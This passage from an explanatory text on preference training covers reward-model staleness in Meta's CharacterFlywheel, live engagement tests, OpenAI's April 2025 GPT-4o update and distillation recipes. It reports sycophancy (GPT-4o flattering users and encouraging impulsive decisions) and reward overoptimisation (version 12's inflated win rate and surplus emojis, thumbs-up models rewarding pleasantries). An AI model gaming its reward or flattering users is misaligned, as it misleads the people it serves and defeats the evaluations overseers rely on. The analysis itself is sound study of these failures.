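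Llama 3's annotators could also edit the answer they preferred, either directly or by telling the model what to change. The reward model then learned to rank the edited answer above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one. Editing lets people express a preference for something that neither model offered. General English made up 82% of Llama 3's comparisons, coding 7%, reasoning and tool use 6%, and all other languages together 5%.

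### How quickly a reward model went out of date

CharacterFlywheel provides the most direct measurements of stale feedback. In static chats, its annotators read a finished conversation and judged the last response, while in interactive chats they talked to the character themselves and judged each turn. Nie and colleagues added a new batch of comparisons to the reward model's training data about once a month and tested each reward model on every batch. The table compares the September 2024 reward model with models whose training data included the batch being tested.

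| Test batch (2024) | September model, static | Updated model, static | September model, interactive | Updated model, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 72.5% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| October | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November | 55.8% | 72.5% | 50.0% | 62.8% |
| December | 57.5% | 74.2% | 51.3% | 66.9% |

Across all the models, accuracy on later batches was roughly 55% to 60% for static chats and 50% to 55% for interactive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer still optimising against the September model would have had almost no information about which of two new interactive responses people preferred. More old data helped only slightly. The November model, trained on all the data up to then, reached 62% for static chats and 55% for interactive ones on the December batch, and adding the December comparisons raised both figures by 12 points.

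Updated models did as well on the later batches as the September model had on its own data, so the comparisons were not simply getting harder. Anthropic's final reward model, by contrast, was right on 74% of comparisons between the original model's answers but only 67% of those between the latest models' answers, even though it had trained on both. This is probably because better answers are harder to tell apart.

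The September model in the table lost most of its accuracy within a month and then stayed about level. If the policy's steady improvement were the only cause, accuracy should have kept falling. Each batch seems to have had its own peculiarities, which could have come from the deployed models, the mix of characters and prompts, new product features or the annotators. If the test pairs shared these peculiarities with the training pairs from the same batch, the updated models' figures somewhat overstate their accuracy. Even so, a reward model needs some labels from the conditions in which it will be used, and a large stock of old labels is a poor substitute.

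Disagreement between annotators can hide such improvements. In a separate test, three annotators judged each pair. Training raised accuracy from 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed, but hardly changed it when the test used one annotator's label chosen at random. Results were almost the same whether the training data kept only unanimous pairs, every label, or one random label per pair. The test set that revealed the improvement contained only unanimous pairs, so the experiment can't show how each choice affects a minority's preferences.

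### What live users did

Before the public launch in July 2024, people compared each CharacterFlywheel version with the previous one. The new version won between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time, while the reward models had predicted 53.6% to 57.6%. These small gains added up, and the win rate against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh. If that rise were split into four equal steps under the Bradley-Terry model, each version would beat the previous one 52.3% of the time, which fits the direct comparisons well.

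After the launch, Meta tested each version on randomly chosen users for seven days. It measured breadth, the average share of periods in which a user engaged with the characters, and depth, the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Seven of the eight versions improved both. Version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%, and version 11 raised them by 4.5% and 18.2%. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the new versions caused people to use the product more. Depth excludes people who don't engage, so it would rise if the least interested users left, but that is unlikely to explain these two results because breadth rose as well.

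Version 12 was the exception, with no measurable change in breadth and a 2.9% fall in depth. A reward model trained on users' conversations had given it a 70.7% win rate over its predecessor, well above the usual 50% to 65%. Another, trained on internal testers' conversations, gave it only 43.7%. The policy had also begun to use far more emojis. This is overoptimisation, measured with real users instead of a gold reward. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning. The three later versions stayed within the limit and did better, though a threshold based on one failure can only be approximate.

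Another of Meta's live tests isolated the effect of using more recent prompts. Starting from the same checkpoint, the team ran reinforcement learning on conversations with either the latest model or earlier ones. The recent conversations gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the earlier ones. The team relabelled no data for this test, so the result suggests that part of the benefit of a new round comes from people's conversations with the new model, which a developer can collect without asking for preferences.

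Engagement is a commercial goal, and a person can spend more time with a chatbot without being better off. Training for engagement also weakened the model's other skills. Its seventh version scored 50.5% on a set of difficult mathematics problems and 66.6% on a programming benchmark, while Meta's general-purpose model of the same size scored 68.0% and 86.0%.

### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

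GPT-4o shows what can happen when the reward includes users' reactions. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model, then the default in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

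OpenAI trains its models against several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI says the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and introduced more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

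The arithmetic of mixed rewards makes this easy to do by accident. Suppose that a flattering answer scores one point less than an honest one on the original reward and three points more on predicted thumbs-ups. If the new signal has a share $w$ of the total, the flattering answer's advantage is

$$-(1-w) + 3w = 4w - 1,$$

so the preferred answer changes once $w$ passes a quarter. No annotator has changed their mind, and the original reward model is as accurate as before. OpenAI has not published the actual shares, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. The update changed several things together, so its account doesn't establish that the thumbs data alone would have caused the problem.

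The usual checks failed to stop the release. Automatic evaluations looked good, and users in small live tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy and gave the positive numbers more weight. A live test that measures users' approval can't detect that a model has become sycophantic. OpenAI later said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the quantitative results were good.

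Nie and colleagues found similar faults in their own data for CharacterFlywheel. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups learned to reward pleasantries. Users also tended to skip the button when the model asked a useful clarifying question and press it after the final answer, which favoured long answers over questions. The team therefore used predicted thumbs-ups only to help select examples for SFT, and kept annotators' preferences as the main reward. Selection limits the damage because it can only choose among answers the model already writes.

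Feedback buttons also give users very unequal influence, ranging from none for someone who never presses them to a great deal for someone who presses them after every pleasant exchange. Developers can reduce this imbalance by limiting how much data comes from one source. CharacterFlywheel, for example, capped each character at 3% of its selected conversations.

### Specialist models and distillation

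A developer can also train separate models for separate skills and then combine them. Meta did a version of this for Llama 3 by continuing to pretrain one copy on a trillion tokens, mostly code, and giving this code expert its own SFT and DPO. Annotators then used the expert to produce better programming answers to judge, and it also wrote candidate answers for the main model's SFT data. Llama 2's smaller chat models had also been trained on answers written by the largest one. In both cases, people's preferences about one model's responses influenced another model through its training data.

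Two more recent recipes centre on training specialist models and using them to teach a single final model. DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, describes specialists for fields such as mathematics and programming, all trained from the same base model. The specialists generated training data for the final model, which then went through reinforcement learning on all the fields together. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, from January 2026, describes on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers and learns from specialist teachers that score them token by token. In the simplest form of this method, the student $\pi$ minimises its divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T)$ from the teacher $\pi_T$.

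If the teacher is the exact optimum of a KL-penalised objective, the student's value on that objective is a constant minus β times this divergence, as derived earlier. Copying the teacher is therefore the same problem as the original preference training, with the same reward and anchor. The student inherits any bias in how the teacher's labellers were weighted, even if its developers never see a human label. Real teachers fall short of the optimum, so the student also copies accidental results of their training.

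When a student model learns from several teachers, the developer decides which teacher guides it on each kind of prompt. A teacher trained with rewards that a program checks reflects little human preference beyond what was in its SFT data. People's judgements matter most for open-ended writing, advice and safety, where no program can check the answer. Even for these prompts, a developer may replace human comparisons with a model that grades answers against written criteria, as DeepSeek did for general tasks. Preferences then come from the people who wrote the criteria and from the grader's training data, so the number of labels no longer measures anyone's influence.

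The older sequence of SFT followed by DPO is still in use. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project to build open language models, describes this sequence, with a penalty during DPO for moving away from the reference model. The developers built separate preference datasets for their 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models and released both, so other developers can inspect the preference pairs directly, which most recipes don't allow.

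### Reading a recipe as evidence

These accounts are strongest where a developer ran a controlled test, as Anthropic did with equal amounts of data and Meta did with prompts from different periods. Such tests do not explain most of the progress from version to version. For Llama 2's fifth version, the team had added PPO as well as new comparisons. CharacterFlywheel's ninth version introduced image generation, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only model, and the tenth let the model offer pictures unprompted. The live tests establish that those versions increased engagement, but the gain did not come entirely from another round of preference feedback.

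Developers also choose what to publish. Version 12 appears in a report about a series that succeeded, and OpenAI explained its GPT-4o update after millions of users could already see the problem. If a company tried frequent re-anchoring and went back to a fixed reference because the model got worse, it would have little reason to report this. If such failures are common, the features that published recipes share are riskier than they look. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are partial exceptions because their developers released many of the comparisons behind their decisions.

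How much each labeller contributed is the hardest part of a training recipe to recover. Developers often give the size of a dataset and sometimes describe how they recruited annotators, but they rarely say how many labels each person supplied. Anthropic's disclosure that about 20 people produced 80% of its data is unusually informative, yet it is compatible with each of them supplying 4% or with one person supplying half of the data. Whose preferences the model learned would differ greatly between these two cases.
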